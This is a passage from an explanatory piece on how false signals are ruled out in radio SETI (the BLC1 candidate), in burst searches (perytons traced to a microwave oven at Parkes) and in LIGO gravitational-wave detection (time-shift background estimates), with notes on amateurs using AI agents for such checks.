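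The "off" pointings also have to be long enough. Sensitivity grows with the square root of observing time, so a five-minute pointing is about 2.4 times less sensitive than a 30-minute one. A signal at 15 times the noise in a 30-minute "on" pointing would be only about 6 times the noise in a five-minute "off" pointing, and a search with a threshold of 10 would miss it there.

A second check uses the frequency. The Earth's rotation continually changes the telescope's speed relative to the star, which makes the received frequency drift by

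drift = frequency × acceleration / speed of light

At the equator, the Earth's rotation accelerates a telescope by 0.034 metres per second squared. This makes a 982-megahertz signal from space drift in frequency by up to 0.11 hertz per second, or about 200 hertz in half an hour. A signal with no drift probably comes from a transmitter on the ground. But drift doesn't prove that a signal comes from space, since satellites move and cheap electronics change frequency as they warm up.

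The best-known candidate, BLC1, passed both checks. The Breakthrough Listen project recorded it at 982 megahertz in April 2019, while the Parkes radio telescope in Australia was observing Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. Smith and colleagues (2021) reported that the search detected about 4.2 million narrow signals, of which 5,160 appeared towards the star but not in the "off" pointings. Only BLC1, which lasted for hours and drifted in frequency, passed closer inspection.

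Sheikh and colleagues (2021) then searched the rest of the data for signals that drifted in the same way. They found about 60 at other frequencies, and these also appeared when the telescope pointed away from the star, so they had to be local. The gaps between the signals' frequencies matched multiples of the frequencies used by common electronic oscillators. BLC1 belonged to the same group. Several sources of interference had mixed to produce it, and it happened to be too weak to detect, or absent, during the "off" pointings. The team never identified the device responsible.

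Searching for lookalikes is a good task for an agent, because it requires patience more than new ideas. The agent should search all frequencies and all dates, including observations of other targets. It should also include lookalikes that fail the on–off test, since those are the most informative.

### The microwave oven at Parkes

Short bursts need different checks. When a radio burst crosses the thin gas between galaxies, its low frequencies arrive later than its high ones:

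delay = 4.15 milliseconds × DM / (frequency in gigahertz)²

A radio burst's dispersion measure (DM) describes how much gas it has crossed. A burst with a DM of 400 reaches a telescope about 0.4 seconds later at 1.2 gigahertz than at 1.5. This delay at lower frequencies is the usual sign that a burst comes from far away.

From 1998 on, the Parkes telescope recorded bursts with a similar sweep, which astronomers came to call perytons. Its receiver observed 13 neighbouring patches of sky at once, and a distant burst should have been strong in only one or a few of them. Perytons appeared in all 13, which suggested a source near the telescope. They also occurred mostly during working hours.

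In January 2015, a new monitor for radio interference recorded signals at about 2.4 gigahertz, where microwave ovens operate, at the same moments as three perytons. This led Petroff and colleagues (2015) to test the ovens at the site. They found that opening a running oven's door could produce a peryton if the telescope was pointing in a suitable direction. The oven gave off a brief burst at lower frequencies as it shut down.

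The sweep alone was poor evidence, since a kitchen appliance could imitate it. Data the search didn't use, from the other patches of sky, the time of day and a separate receiver, exposed the imitation. An agent that has only the final list of bursts can't make those comparisons, so an amateur should download the data from all the receiver's beams if they are public.

### Shifting one detector's clock

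A gravitational wave briefly stretches and squeezes space. The two LIGO detectors, in Washington state and Louisiana, measure changes in length far smaller than an atomic nucleus, so ground motion, scattered laser light and electronic faults produce false signals, called glitches. Some look very much like the signal from two heavy black holes merging.

A real wave travels at the speed of light and crosses the roughly 3,000 kilometres between the detectors in at most 10 milliseconds. Searches therefore require matching signals within about 15 milliseconds of each other, which allows for timing errors. The expected number of chance matches is

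rate in detector 1 × rate in detector 2 × 2 × time window × observing time

If each of the two detectors had a glitch every 100 seconds, either one alone would give 864 false signals a day. Requiring a match between them would reduce that to one chance match about every four days, which is still far too often when real events are expected to be rare.

Glitches vary in strength and shape, so researchers measure the rate of false matches from the data. They shift one detector's record by a tenth of a second or more, which is too long for a real wave to cause a match, and run the search again. Each new shift gives another set of false matches.

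Abbott and colleagues (2016) used this method for the first detection, a merger of two black holes recorded on September 14, 2015. They had 16 days of data from both detectors. With shifts of a tenth of a second, 16 days allow about 14 million different shifts, which together provide about 600,000 years of data without real coincidences. None of the false matches was as strong as the event. The team had searched for three classes of signal, so they divided by three and concluded that noise would produce such an event less than once in 203,000 years. The probability of it happening in 16 days was therefore below about

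16 days / 203,000 years ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷

The 600,000 years of shifted data reuse the same 16 days, so they can't include a kind of glitch that didn't happen in that time. Shifting also can't measure disturbances that reach both detectors together, such as magnetic pulses from powerful lightning, because it separates the two detectors' recordings of them, just as it would for a real wave. LIGO uses magnetometers and other sensors to look for these disturbances.

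The collaboration also tested its own members in September 2010, when a few of them secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate the signal from a merger. The others found it, estimated that noise would produce one like it about once in 7,000 years, and prepared a paper before learning in March 2011 that the signal had been planted.

An amateur can try time shifts on LIGO's public data, again giving the agent the same freedom on the shifted data as on the real data. The error rates researchers have measured for agents on tables and simulated star motions can't replace these checks, because those data don't contain LIGO's glitches or a radio telescope's interference.
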